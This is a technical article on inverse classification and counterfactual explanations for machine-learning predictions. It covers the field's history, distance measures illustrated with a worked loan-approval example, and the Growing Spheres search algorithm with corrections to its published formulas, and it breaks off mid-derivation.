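# Inverse classification: explaining a prediction by the nearest input that is classified differently

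## What inverse classification is and where it came from

Inverse classification is the task of finding a change to an input that moves it into another predicted class, where the change must be either as small as possible or within a fixed limit. In ordinary classification, a bank might feed an applicant's details into a model that returns "approve" or "refuse". If the model returns "refuse", inverse classification looks for changes to those details that would make it return "approve".

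Inverse classification began as a way to help people make decisions. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to make machine-learning models' predictions understandable to people, later used it to explain single predictions. They compare an input with the nearest input that the model classifies differently, and give the difference between the two as the explanation. The result is now more often called a counterfactual explanation.

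### The task

A classifier is a function $f$ that assigns a class to every input. Each input $x$ is a list of numbers, one for each feature (an income, an age, the brightness of a pixel), so it is a point in the feature space, which has one dimension per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the surface where the predicted class changes is the decision boundary. For a very simple model, the boundary is a straight line or a flat plane. For a neural network, or for a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, the boundary can bend and enclose isolated pockets, and nobody can write it down in a form a person could read.

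How to search for the boundary depends on how much access one has to the model. Engineers who have its parameters can compute which way to move the input. Many people who want an explanation have at most black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and see predictions.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, state the problem compactly for a classifier with two classes. An ally of $x$ is any input that the classifier puts in the same class as $x$, and an enemy is any input that it puts in the other. A cost function $c(x, e)$ says how large the move from $x$ to $e$ is. The search is for the cheapest enemy:

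$$e^* = \arg\min_{e} \{\, c(x, e) \;:\; f(e) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

The user then reads the difference vector $e^* - x$, which lists feature by feature what would have to change. Nothing in the formula requires $e^*$ to be a real case. A search may take it from a dataset or make it up, and Laugel and colleagues make it up. (Security researchers solve much the same problem to produce adversarial examples, inputs with barely perceptible alterations that fool a classifier.)

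### A loan refused

Suppose a bank looks only at income and savings, both in scaled units, and approves a loan if 3 × income + 4 × savings is at least 12. An applicant with income 1 and savings 1 scores 7, so the bank refuses the loan.

The decision boundary is the line where the score equals 12. If we measure a change by its straight-line distance, the nearest approved point lies in the direction perpendicular to this line. The score rises fastest in that direction, which is 3 parts income to 4 parts savings. Moving one unit that way adds 0.6 to income and 0.8 to savings, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. This raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, the amount the applicant lacks. So the nearest enemy is (1.6, 1.8), at distance 1, and the difference vector is (0.6, 0.8).

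The bank refused the loan with income at 1 and savings at 1, and would have approved it if income had been 0.6 higher and savings 0.8 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives a similar explanation for an applicant who was refused a loan because their income was £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

The example is easy because we know the bank's rule and can calculate the nearest input that is classified differently. With only black-box access, we have to search for that input. Laugel and colleagues built the Growing Spheres algorithm to do this.

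### Where the name came from

Mannino and Koushik used the name in the title of their 2000 article in *Decision Support Systems*, *The Cost Minimizing Inverse Classification Problem*. They treated the task as a decision problem in which someone wants to move a case into a better class at the lowest cost. Lash, Lin and colleagues (2016) based one of their search procedures in *Generalized Inverse Classification* on that article. By their account, the 2000 article assigned a cost to changing each feature but did not separate out features that nobody can change, such as age, or limit the total cost. *A potential use of data envelopment analysis for the inverse classification problem* (2002) applied a technique from operations research to the same problem of moving a case into "a different and more desirable class".

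Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2009), in *A Framework for Inverse Classification*, used the name for a somewhat different problem. In their records, some fields are known, such as a customer's demographics, and others are left empty because they represent actions a company has yet to choose, such as which promotional mailers to send. Each record also includes the class the company wants it to have. The algorithm searches the training data for combinations of values where that class dominates, and uses them to fill the empty fields. These fields have no original values, so the method does not favour small changes. In the loan example, if income were left blank and savings held at 1, an income of 5 would serve at least as well as 2.67, which is roughly the lowest income that earns approval. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010), in *The Inverse Classification Problem*, extended a 2006 conference paper, so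 this version of the task dates back to at least 2006.

Barbella, Benzaid and colleagues proposed using such a search as an explanation as early as 2009, in *Understanding Support Vector Machine Classifications via a Recommender System-Like Approach*. Support vector machines separate two classes with a surface that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. They are accurate but hard to interpret. Inspired by websites that explain a recommendation by what other users did, Barbella and colleagues proposed showing the user which training cases most influenced a decision. They also proposed showing which features would have to change, and by how much, to bring the case onto the separating surface. They called the computation of those changes "border classification". In the loan example, it would return a point on the line where the score is 12, such as (1.6, 1.8).

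Martens and Provost applied the idea to text in *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (2011). A document classifier can have tens of thousands or even millions of words as features, so a list of their weights is too long to be a useful explanation. Martens and Provost instead looked for words whose removal from the document would change its predicted class. The 2014 journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, reports that these explanations improve understanding of the reasons for a decision, of the model, and of the business that uses it.

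Wachter and colleagues followed in November 2017, approaching the idea from law. They were writing about a dispute over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that one can explain a decision to the person it concerns without disclosing how the model works, by stating which facts would have led to a different result. The term "counterfactual" came from philosophy, as did the idea of the closest possible world, which here means the smallest change to the facts that alters the outcome. They presented this as a new type of explanation, though they named Martens and Provost as the nearest work in machine learning and objected that its method can only delete words.

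In December 2017 Laugel and colleagues offered the same search as an explanation under the older name. They cite Mannino and Koushik for the problem and claim only its application to interpretability as their own. They do not cite Wachter and colleagues, and the two groups seem to have reached the idea independently. In the doctoral thesis *Local Post-hoc Interpretability for Black-box Classifiers* (2020), Laugel formulates the counterfactual explanation as a least-cost search and identifies that search as an inverse classification problem. Given the earlier work by Barbella and by Martens, 2017 is better seen as the year the explanatory use became general and gained a lasting name than as the year it was invented.

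### Changing a case and understanding a decision

*A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016) opens with a person who is turned down for a loan and wonders why, but wonders even more what to do differently next time. The rest of the paper addresses the second question. Its method looks for the changes that raise the predicted probability of the wanted class as much as possible while keeping their total cost within a budget. For one patient in the paper's heart-disease data, the recommended changes cut the model's estimate of risk from 32% to 3%.

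A search like this can give good advice without explaining the prediction, as Laugel's thesis points out about one of the algorithms from Lash's group. The search may run out of budget before it reaches the boundary, or it may stall at a point from which no small step helps. In either case, it returns a point with the same class as the original. If the loan applicant has a budget of 0.8 in straight-line distance, the best available move is to (1.48, 1.64), which scores 11. The applicant is then one point short instead of five, which could matter if the bank's rule or the applicant's luck shifts a little. But both points are refused, so comparing them does not show where the boundary between refusal and approval lies.

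Conversely, a change that nobody could act on can be very informative about the model. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They then looked for the changes to a student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. Once they had restricted race to the two values that occur in the data, the changes for black students always included changing their race to white. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's predictions depend on race, which could give a student grounds to challenge the prediction. Wachter and colleagues count contesting a decision as an aim in its own right, alongside understanding it and learning how to get a better one.

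The two purposes also differ in how much realism they need. People have to be able to carry out the advice they are given, so an absurd recommendation is a failure. Laugel and colleagues are willing to accept an absurd enemy because they want to learn about the classifier, whether or not its predictions are correct.

The single nearest enemy is also not always the best answer to either question. Wachter and colleagues warn that it may require changing a fact that is correct and that the person cannot alter, even though a slightly larger change to something else would have worked. If the loan applicant's income is fixed, they cannot reach (1.6, 1.8), but savings of 2.25 with income still at 1 would also win approval, at distance 1.25. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. This makes sense for advice, and probably for understanding too, since each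 one shows another place where the boundary lies.

### Why explain by comparison

People who need an explanation often can't see inside the model or access its training data. Laugel and colleagues imagine a physician using a diagnostic tool who knows nothing about its algorithm or the patients it was trained on. Other users can reach a model only through a programming interface. None of them can use explanation methods that inspect a model's structure or search its training data for influential cases. But comparing a case with a similar one that is classified differently requires only the case itself and the model's predictions.

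Laugel and colleagues also appeal to the way people learn, citing Watson and Shipman's 2008 finding that examples helped students see abstract concepts that more formal explanations had left obscure. Laugel's thesis adds the example of a child learning to name animals, who is told that this rabbit would be a hare if its ears were longer. It also cites psychological research on how readily people imagine alternatives after something has gone wrong, as they might after being refused a loan. This support is indirect, because the studies are about classrooms and everyday thought, and in the 2017 paper Laugel and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They gave worked examples and counted how few features the explanations changed.

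The usual alternative is a feature-importance score, a number for each feature that indicates how strongly it bears on the prediction. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It generates many inputs, runs the model on them, fits a linear model to the outputs with more weight on inputs close to $x$, and reports the coefficients. If the bank's model returned its score, this fit would recover the weights 3 and 4, and the applicant would learn that a unit of savings counts for somewhat more than a unit of income. But the applicant would not learn how close the application was to being approved. The difference vector (0.6, 0.8) has the same proportions as the weights and also shows how much income and savings would have to change. Anyone who can query the model can check this by submitting (1.6, 1.8).

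The proportions agree only because the bank's boundary is straight and changes are measured by straight-line distance. On a curved boundary, the local slope can be misleading. Laugel and colleagues cite work by Baehrens and co-authors in which slope-based explanations sometimes pointed away from the boundary for cases at the edge of the training data. Wachter and colleagues object more broadly that the makers of simple local approximations must trade accuracy against both ease of understanding and the size of the region in which the approximation holds, and that a lay reader cannot know what they gave up.

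Importance scores are often designed to have some statistical robustness, as Laugel and colleagues acknowledge. A difference vector, by contrast, describes the model's behaviour only locally and is not a causal claim. This matters little to an applicant who wants to understand one refusal, but an auditor who wants to know how the bank treats applicants in general would need many comparisons or a different tool.

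## Stating the problem: what counts as nearest

Anyone searching for the nearest input that is classified differently must first decide which classes count as different and how to measure the size of a change. Different choices can give the same applicant very different explanations.

### Which class to reach

When a model has more than two classes, a counterfactual can be the nearest input in any other class, which Laugel calls untargeted, or the nearest in a chosen class, which Laugel calls targeted. Suppose the bank sends applications that score from 10 up to 12 to a loan officer instead of refusing them. For the applicant with income 1 and savings 1, the nearest input with a different outcome is now only 0.6 away, at (1.36, 1.48), which scores 10 and goes to the officer. To learn what would have earned approval, the applicant has to ask for the nearest approved input, which is still (1.6,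 1.8).

Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold to choose a class. Laugel assumes that the user sees only the class, so the method works with any classifier. Wachter and colleagues use the score and look for the nearest input that brings it to a chosen target. For example, they trained a network to predict diabetes risk on a scale from 0 to 1, then looked for the changes that would give a woman a risk of 0.5. For one woman, changing her two-hour serum insulin level to 154.3 gave a score of 0.51.

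With a target score, a user can ask about any level of risk, but hitting a target is different from passing a threshold. The loan applicant needs a score of at least 12, so 13 would also be enough. In Wachter's law-school example, the target was the average predicted grade, and two of the five students shown already had predictions above it. Their counterfactuals therefore describe changes that would lower their predictions. The first student, for example, would have had an average prediction with an entrance-exam score of 34 instead of 39.

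### Four measures of a change

Write $d$ for the difference vector and $d_i$ for the change in feature $i$. The four usual measures of the vector's size are

$$\|d\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}, \quad \|d\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |d_i|, \quad \|d\|_0 = \#\{i : d_i \neq 0\}, \quad \|d\|_\infty = \max_i |d_i|$$

The l2 measure is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The l1 measure, also called Manhattan distance, adds up the sizes of the changes. The l0 measure counts how many features change, and l-infinity is the size of the largest single change. The l0 measure is not strictly a norm (a mathematical length), because doubling a change should double its length but doesn't alter the count. A literature review, *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found that all four were in use and that l1 was the most common.

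In the loan example, the score is 5 points short, and a unit of savings adds 4 points while a unit of income adds 3. The l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, so the nearest input that gains the 5 points raises only savings, giving (1, 2.25) at a distance of 1.25. The l-infinity distance is the size of the largest change, so raising income by as much as savings adds no distance. The nearest input then raises both by 5/7, or about 0.71. The l0 distance is the number of features changed, so raising only savings to 2.25 ties with raising only income to 2.67. Raising only savings to 100 ties with them too, so l0 needs a second measure to break ties.

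| Approved input | Change (income, savings) | l2 | l1 | l0 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.6, 1.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | **1.00** | 1.40 | 2 | 0.80 |
| (1, 2.25) | (0, 1.25) | 1.25 | **1.25** | **1** | 1.25 |
| (1.71, 1.71) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.01 | 1.43 | 2 | **0.71** |
| (2.67, 1) | (1.67, 0) | 1.67 | 1.67 | **1** | 1.67 |

The l1 distance tends to change few features because of the shape formed by all the points within a given distance of $x$. With two features, this shape is a diamond whose corners lie along the axes from $x$. As the diamond grows, it usually first touches a straight boundary at a corner, where only one feature has changed. For l2 the shape is a circle, which usually touches the boundary where both features have changed. For l-infinity it is a square, which usually touches at a corner, where both features have changed by the same amount. An l1 explanation is therefore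 likely to be short, but this isn't guaranteed, because the diamond may touch along an edge if the boundary curves or a feature has a maximum value.

Which measure is right depends on what the distance represents. If it represents effort, *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022) makes a reasonable case for l1, because when features are independent and the effort of changing each one grows in proportion to the change, the total effort is the sum. By this measure, (1.6, 1.8) takes 1.4 units of effort rather than 1. But l-infinity might be better for an applicant who can work on income and savings at the same time and mainly wants to know how long it will take. Wachter and colleagues give another reason for l1. People can use a counterfactual to check their records for mistakes, and l1 fits the assumption that such mistakes are independent and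 occasionally large.

### Units and weights

All of these measures except l0 depend on the units of the features. Suppose the bank starts recording income in units half as large. The applicant's income becomes 2, the rule becomes 1.5 × income + 4 × savings, and every decision stays the same. But reaching the nearest approved input by straight-line distance now takes an increase of 0.21 in income, measured in the old units, and 1.10 in savings, instead of 0.6 and 0.8. If income units were twice as large as the original ones, each unit would add 6 points, and the smallest l1 change would be to income alone instead of savings alone.

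Rescaling a feature amounts to giving it a weight. If income has weight 1 and savings has weight 3, gaining a point through savings adds 0.75 to the distance, while gaining one through income adds 0.33. The l1 answer is then to raise income by 1.67 and leave savings unchanged. The answer switches from savings to income when the weight on savings passes 4/3, and at exactly 4/3 every mixture of the two that gains the required points is equally near. A small adjustment to the weights can therefore replace an l1 explanation with one that has no feature in common with it, while the l2 answer would shift only a little.

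Wachter and colleagues showed how much this matters with their law-school network. Grade averages vary by a few points and exam scores by tens of points, so without any weighting, a large change in grades looks small. They compared three cost functions: squared l2 distance, the same with each squared difference divided by the feature's standard deviation, and a weighted l1 distance. These are the results for two white students, each of whom the search moved to an average prediction:

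| Cost function | Student with grades 2.7, exam 18.3 | Student with grades 3.7, exam 48.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared l2, unweighted | grades 8.4, exam 20.6 | grades −1.6, exam 45.9 |
| Squared l2, weighted | grades 2.9, exam 34.1 | grades 3.5, exam 33.1 |
| l1, weighted | grades 2.7, exam 34.9 | grades 3.7, exam 32.4 |

The search produced a meaningless negative grade average only because of the units. Both weighted versions give believable values, and the l1 version also leaves grades unchanged.

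The weights in that l1 version come from the median absolute deviation (MAD), which measures how much a feature varies across a dataset. For feature $k$, with $X_{j,k}$ its value for person $j$,

$$\mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \left| X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k} \right|, \qquad c(x, e) = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - e_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

If five past applicants have savings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the median is 3 and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 17. The median of those distances, the MAD, is 1. If the richest applicant had 5 instead of 20, the MAD would still be 1, but the standard deviation would drop from about 7.1 to 1.4. Wachter and colleagues preferred the MAD because a few extreme cases barely affect it. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) adds that the weighted distance is, in a limited sense, free of units. If the bank records income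 in units half the size, every income and the MAD of income double, so the ratio of an income difference to the MAD stays the same.

Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less in any feature that varies a lot between people. If incomes had three times the MAD of savings among the bank's applicants, a one-unit change in savings would add three times as much to the distance as a one-unit change in income, and the applicant would get the answer "income +1.67". This is a sensible default, and Wachter and colleagues offer it as a first choice to refine for each task. But variation between people is a poor guide to what one person can change. For example, ages vary widely, but nobody can lower their own age. The MAD is also zero for any feature on which more than half the people share a value, as often happens with yes-or-no features, and the formula then divides by zero.

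Calculating a MAD also requires data, which someone with only black-box access may not have. Laugel and colleagues assume that all features are already on the same range, but a user without data would have to know or guess those ranges. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, questions whether one fixed cost function can suit everybody. Beretta treats effort as subjective and presents an interactive tool in which users change the features themselves and judge which changes are plausible.

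Other measures use the data in different ways. Mahalanobis distance takes account of correlations, so if income and savings usually rise together, raising both counts as a smaller change than it would if they were unrelated. Another measure is the share of the population that a change moves a person past. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists many such measures and notes that the choice significantly affects the results.

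*Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses a weighted cosine distance, which compares the directions of two inputs from the origin and ignores their lengths. In the loan example, (1, 1), (1.71, 1.71) and (100, 100) all lie in the same direction, so the distance between any two of them would be zero. Cosine distance could not pick out a nearest enemy there without another term.

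### Categories

The values of a categorical feature, such as race, occupation or type of housing, don't have natural distances between them. The law-school data coded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the search treated it as an ordinary number, so one student's counterfactual had a race of 0.3 and another's −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once with it held at 1, and keeping the closer result. This works for one feature, but ten yes-or-no features would require 1,024 searches.

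A feature with several categories usually becomes several columns, one per category, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. Moving from renting to owning then changes two columns, so one change counts as two under both l0 and l1. The 2025 paper that uses cosine distance avoids this by treating the columns of each feature as a single block.

Gower distance is a common way to combine numerical and categorical features. It divides each numerical change by the feature's range, counts each change of category as 1, and averages over all features. If savings range from 0 to 5, raising them by 1.25 adds 0.25 to the sum before averaging. Switching from renting to owning adds 1, as much as going from the lowest savings in the data to the highest. A search that minimises Gower distance will therefore tend to avoid changing categories, even when the model relies on them heavily. *counterfactuals*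 (2023), a package for the programming language R, uses Gower distance by default in several search methods and lets users replace it, for instance with l0.

Recent work has not settled on one way to measure distance when inputs have both numerical and categorical features. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual methods, combines Euclidean distance on numerical features with a count of changed categories, and weights them by the number of features of each type. *FlowCF* (2026) reports the share of changed features separately for each type. Laugel's thesis leaves out unordered categories.

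### Fewer changes or smaller ones

Laugel and colleagues wanted enemies that are close to the original input but also easy to read, on the view that people find explanations with few features simpler. Their 2017 cost function adds the two requirements together:

$$c(x, e) = \|x - e\|_2 + \gamma \, \|x - e\|_0$$

$\gamma$ sets how much extra distance is worth accepting to leave one more feature unchanged. In the loan example, the total to minimise is $1 + 2\gamma$ for (1.6, 1.8) and $1.25 + \gamma$ for (1, 2.25), so the second point, which changes only one feature, counts as nearer when $\gamma$ is greater than 0.25. This threshold depends on the units, and would be 0.5 if the numbers for both features doubled. Laugel and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, which would make the totals 3 and 2.25. Their choice made no difference to their reported explanations, because neither step of their Growing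 Spheres algorithm uses $\gamma$.

By 2020 Laugel had rejected the sum. The thesis argues that distance and number of features are not comparable, so no weighted average of them makes sense, and that an explanation should be simple in addition to being close, not at the expense of being close. Laugel therefore splits the problem in two. The first part is to find an enemy $\tilde{e}$ that is as near as possible in straight-line distance. The second part considers every input $P(\tilde{e})$ that one can make by setting some of the features of $\tilde{e}$ back to their original values, and picks the enemy with the fewest changes:

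$$e_f = \arg\min_{e \in P(\tilde{e})} \{\, \|x - e\|_0 \;:\; f(e) \neq f(x) \,\}$$

Setting a feature back also brings the point closer to $x$, so simplicity seems to come for free.

A proof in the thesis shows that the second part can simplify an explanation only when the first part has overshot the boundary and returned an enemy farther from $x$ than necessary. Suppose the first part found the exact nearest enemy. Setting any changed feature back to its original value would give a point closer to $x$, which therefore couldn't be an enemy, so the second part would have nothing to simplify. In the loan example, setting income back turns (1.6, 1.8) into (1, 1.8), which scores 10.2, and setting savings back gives (1.6, 1), which scores 8.8. The bank refuses both.

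In this example the search would have to overshoot by a lot, because income can only go back to 1 if savings are at least 2.25. That puts $\tilde{e}$ at least 1.25 from the applicant, a quarter further than necessary. A simpler explanation still has to be further away, but how much further depends on how accurate the search is, and a more accurate search may give explanations that change more features. Laugel notes that the search could overshoot on purpose, but rules this out because it would be an explicit trade-off. I would count that against the two-part formulation, since it trades distance for simplicity anyway and doesn't let the user choose how much.

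There are good reasons to accept some extra distance in exchange for changing fewer features. The 2022 paper on robustness argues that people can often act on only a few features, even if this takes more total effort. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that an explanation should point to a few crucial features because readers have limited time and attention to understand it. Laugel's worry still has some force, because with a large $\gamma$ and a curved boundary, the search could return a one-feature change so far away that it reveals little about how the model treats cases like the applicant's.

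An alternative to choosing $\gamma$ is to limit the number of features that may change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the strictest version, in one definition of a counterfactual that allows only a single feature to change, by the smallest possible amount. For the loan applicant, that change is an increase of 1.25 in savings. If two features may change, the distance falls to 1. Showing the applicant both answers would make clear how much distance is added by changing only one feature.

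"As few features as possible" can mean that no feature can be dropped from the explanation, or that no other explanation uses fewer features. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes the two. Suppose changing a person's job would change the prediction, and so would changing income and savings together, but neither alone. Then neither income nor savings can be dropped from the second explanation, but the first uses fewer features. The same paper notes that distance-based methods can give different answers from both.

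Counting features also makes the search harder. The 2025 paper with the cosine distance leaves the count out of any function that a gradient-based search minimises, because the count is non-convex. A more immediate problem is that the count stays flat and then jumps, so its slope gives the search no direction. l1 is appealing partly because it has a usable slope almost everywhere and still tends to change few features. Some methods combine l1 with squared l2, a mixture called the elastic net.

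### On the boundary or just past it

The nearest enemy may not exist. The bank approves a score of exactly 12, so (1.6, 1.8) is the nearest approved input. If the rule required more than 12, the bank would refuse (1.6, 1.8), and there would be approved inputs at distances of 1.01, 1.001 and so on, but none at 1. The distances would have a greatest lower bound (infimum) of 1 but no minimum. The original rule causes the same problem for approved applicants. An applicant at (2, 2) scores 14 and is 0.4 from the boundary, but points on the boundary are approved too, so there is no nearest refused input.

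Günther and colleagues mention a fix, which is to accept a change $v$ if every slightly longer step in the same direction, $(1 + \varepsilon)v$ with $\varepsilon > 0$, reaches the other class. The change (0.6, 0.8) then counts as the smallest under the stricter rule, even though it stops exactly at the boundary. They call an enemy at the smallest possible distance a strong counterfactual, because every closer input must have the original class. A weak counterfactual is an enemy at any distance, and practical search methods usually return one of these.

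For advice, it makes sense to go some way past the boundary. An applicant who aims for (1.6, 1.8) but ends up with savings of 1.79 scores 11.96 and is refused again. If the search requires a score of at least 13, the nearest answer is (1.72, 1.96), at distance 1.2, which leaves room for rounding or a small shortfall. A user who sees only the class can't set a margin in points, but can lengthen the step by a fifth and submit the new input to the model to check its class. The check matters when the boundary is curved, because a longer step may pass through a thin region of the other class and out the far side.

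A margin makes an explanation less accurate. The difference vector (0.72, 0.96) is a fifth longer than the change the bank required, so a reader who doesn't know about the margin will place the boundary too far away.

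## Searching with nothing but predictions

In the loan example, we could calculate the nearest approved input directly from the bank's formula. Someone with black-box access doesn't have the formula and sees only the class of each input they submit. The bank refuses both (0, 0) and (1.59, 1.79), which scores 11.93, so a refusal doesn't show whether the search is getting closer to an approved input.

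One way around this is to submit many inputs near the applicant's and keep the nearest one that the bank approves. Laugel and colleagues built Growing Spheres on this idea. It needs no data apart from the input it explains, but it uses many predictions. Its answers also tend to lie further from the true nearest enemy as the number of features grows.

### Working outwards in layers

Growing Spheres has two stages. The first looks for an enemy that is close in straight-line distance, and the second tries to reduce the number of changed features. For the first stage the user picks a number of points per round, $n$, and a starting radius, $\eta$. A layer is the set of points whose distance from $x$ lies between $a_0$ and $a_1$. The search then runs as follows:

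1. Draw $n$ random points in the ball of radius $\eta$ around $x$ and submit them to the model.
2. If any of them is an enemy, the boundary may be much closer than $\eta$, so halve $\eta$ and draw again. Repeat until a ball yields no enemies.
3. Draw $n$ points in the layer just outside that ball. If they are all allies, move out to the next layer and draw again.
4. When a layer yields at least one enemy, return the one closest to $x$.

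Suppose the search for the loan applicant starts with a radius of 1.6. The boundary is at distance 1, so the bank approves some of the points, and the radius drops to 0.8. The bank refuses everything in this smaller ball. If the layers are 0.1 thick, the next two, from 0.8 to 1.0, also contain only refusals. In the layer from 1.0 to 1.1, the bank approves about 9% of the points. With a few hundred points, the nearest approved point will usually be close to (1.6, 1.8).

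The 2017 listing contains an error that would give the wrong result in this run. After the halving, it sets $a_0 = \eta$ and $a_1 = 2\eta$, but then moves both outwards before drawing any points. It therefore skips the layer from $\eta$ to $2\eta$ and starts sampling in the layer from $2\eta$ to $3\eta$. For the applicant, it would search the ball of radius 0.8, then the layer from 1.6 to 2.4, and return an enemy at least 1.6 away.

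This gap hardly matters if $\eta$ is tiny and the first ball is empty. But if $\eta$ had to be halved, the last ball yielded no enemies and the one before it, twice the size, yielded some. The nearest enemy then probably lies between $\eta$ and $2\eta$, which is the layer the listing skips. *Comparison-based Inverse Classification for Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2018) corrected the order, so that the search draws points before moving outwards. Laugel's thesis keeps the corrected order and sets the thickness of the layers, $w$, separately from $\eta$. Laugel also points out there that anyone who already knows of one enemy can use its distance to set the starting radius, since the nearest enemy can't be further away than that.

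### Spreading points evenly through a layer

To draw a random point in a layer, one needs a random direction and a random distance. For the direction, one can draw $d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per feature, and divide each by the length of the vector they form. This makes all directions equally likely.

The distance takes more care, because the outer part of a layer has more room than the inner part. The volume of a $d$-dimensional ball grows as the $d$-th power of its radius, so the share of a layer's volume that lies within distance $r$ of the centre is

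$$F(r) = \frac{r^d - a_0^d}{a_1^d - a_0^d}$$

If $U$ is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting $F(r) = U$ and solving for $r$ gives the correct rule:

$$r = \left(a_0^d + U\,(a_1^d - a_0^d)\right)^{1/d}$$

Neither published rule agrees with it. In 2017 and 2018, Laugel and colleagues drew the distance evenly between $a_0$ and $a_1$, which puts too many points near the inner edge. The thesis prints $r = a_0 + a_1 U^{1/d}$. This is correct for a ball, where $a_0$ is zero, but in a layer it gives distances of up to $a_0 + a_1$, well outside the layer. For a layer from 1 to 2, the three rules give these median distances:

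| Rule | 2 features | 58 features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.58 | 1.98 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2020 | 2.41 | 2.98 |

The earlier rule, which draws the distance evenly, does little harm. In a layer from 1 to 1.001 with 58 features, points spread evenly through the volume would be only about 6% more common at the outer edge than at the inner edge. Sampling short distances slightly too often also does little harm when the goal is to find the nearest enemy.

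The 2020 rule is worse because, with 58 features, it would put nearly all the points meant for a thin layer just outside radius $\eta$ at about $2\eta$. This recreates the gap in the 2017 listing, though for a different reason. Both rules may be errors in the printed text that aren't in the authors' software, but anyone who codes the method from the papers will need the correct formula.

### Resetting the smallest changes

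A point drawn at random differs from $x$ in every feature. The second stage of Growing Spheres therefore resets the feature that changed least to its original value and queries the model again. If the point is still an enemy, the method resets the feature with the next smallest change. It starts with the smallest changes because they probably affect the prediction least.

Suppose a coarse first stage returned (1.4, 2.3), which scores 13.4. This raises income by 0.4 and savings by 1.3. Setting income back to 1 gives (1, 2.3), which scores 12.2, and the bank still approves. Setting savings back as well would return the applicant to (1, 1), which the bank rejected, so the algorithm stops and reports "savings +1.3".

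However, the algorithm stops at the first change it cannot drop, even if it could still drop a larger one. At (2.5, 2.3), for example, income has risen by 1.5 and savings by 1.3. Savings is the smaller change, but without it the score is 11.5 and the bank refuses. The algorithm then stops and reports both changes. Trying income as well would have led it to (1, 2.3) again, with one change instead of two. Trying every feature once takes at most $d$ predictions, far fewer than the thousands that the first stage uses. Trying every combination would guarantee the fewest changes, but there are $2^d$ combinations.

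Like distance, the order of resetting depends on the features' scales. If the bank recorded savings in units a tenth as large, the change in savings at (2.5, 2.3) would be 13, and the algorithm would start with income and succeed.

### Why an exact answer cannot be made simpler

The second stage can reset features only if the first stage missed the exact nearest enemy $e^*$. Resetting any changed feature of $e^*$ to its value in $x$ gives a point closer to $x$, which must be an ally (Proposition 1 of Laugel's thesis).

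In symbols, if $z$ is the result of resetting a non-empty set $I$ of the changed features, then

$$\|x - z\|_2^2 = \|x - e^*\|_2^2 - \sum_{i \in I} (e^*_i - x_i)^2 < \|x - e^*\|_2^2$$

At (1.6, 1.8), which is 1 away from the applicant, resetting income leaves a distance of 0.8 and resetting savings leaves 0.6.

The same subtraction shows how much overshoot a simplification needs. Let $\delta$ be the distance to the nearest enemy and $\tilde{e}$ the enemy that the first stage found. After the resetting, the point must still be at least $\delta$ away, so

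$$\sum_{i \in I} (\tilde{e}_i - x_i)^2 \le \|x - \tilde{e}\|_2^2 - \delta^2$$

For (1.4, 2.3), the right-hand side is 1.85 − 1 = 0.85. The squared change in income, 0.16, is within this limit, but the squared change in savings, 1.69, is not. Being within the limit is necessary but not sufficient, because the point must also lie on the correct side of the boundary.

A small experiment in the thesis illustrates this. On an artificial dataset with two features, whose points form two interlocking crescents, Growing Spheres found enemies almost on the boundary. The second stage could simplify only 2 of the 32 explanations.

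### What many features do to a random search

A few hundred points per layer cover every direction well when there are two features, but almost none when there are 58. The reason can be seen by considering a flat boundary at distance $\delta$.

A step of length $r$ from $x$ in a random direction crosses the boundary only if it takes the point at least $\delta$ straight toward the boundary. A direction is a vector of length 1, so the squares of its $d$ components add up to 1, and each component is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size. A random step of length $r$ therefore takes the point only about $r/\sqrt{d}$ toward or away from the boundary, and must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the direct route to cross it.

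Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a precise version of this while studying why image classifiers tolerate random noise but misclassify images after tiny, carefully chosen changes. They showed that, for a flat boundary, the amount of random noise needed to change the class is, with high probability, on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times the distance to the boundary. For an image of 784 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is 28.

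Growing Spheres does better than a single random direction because it tries thousands and keeps the best. To estimate how much better, one can ask at what distance $r$ a layer of $n$ points should contain one enemy on average. The chance that a random direction has a component greater than $t$ towards the boundary is

$$P(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, I_{1-t^2}\!\left(\tfrac{d-1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

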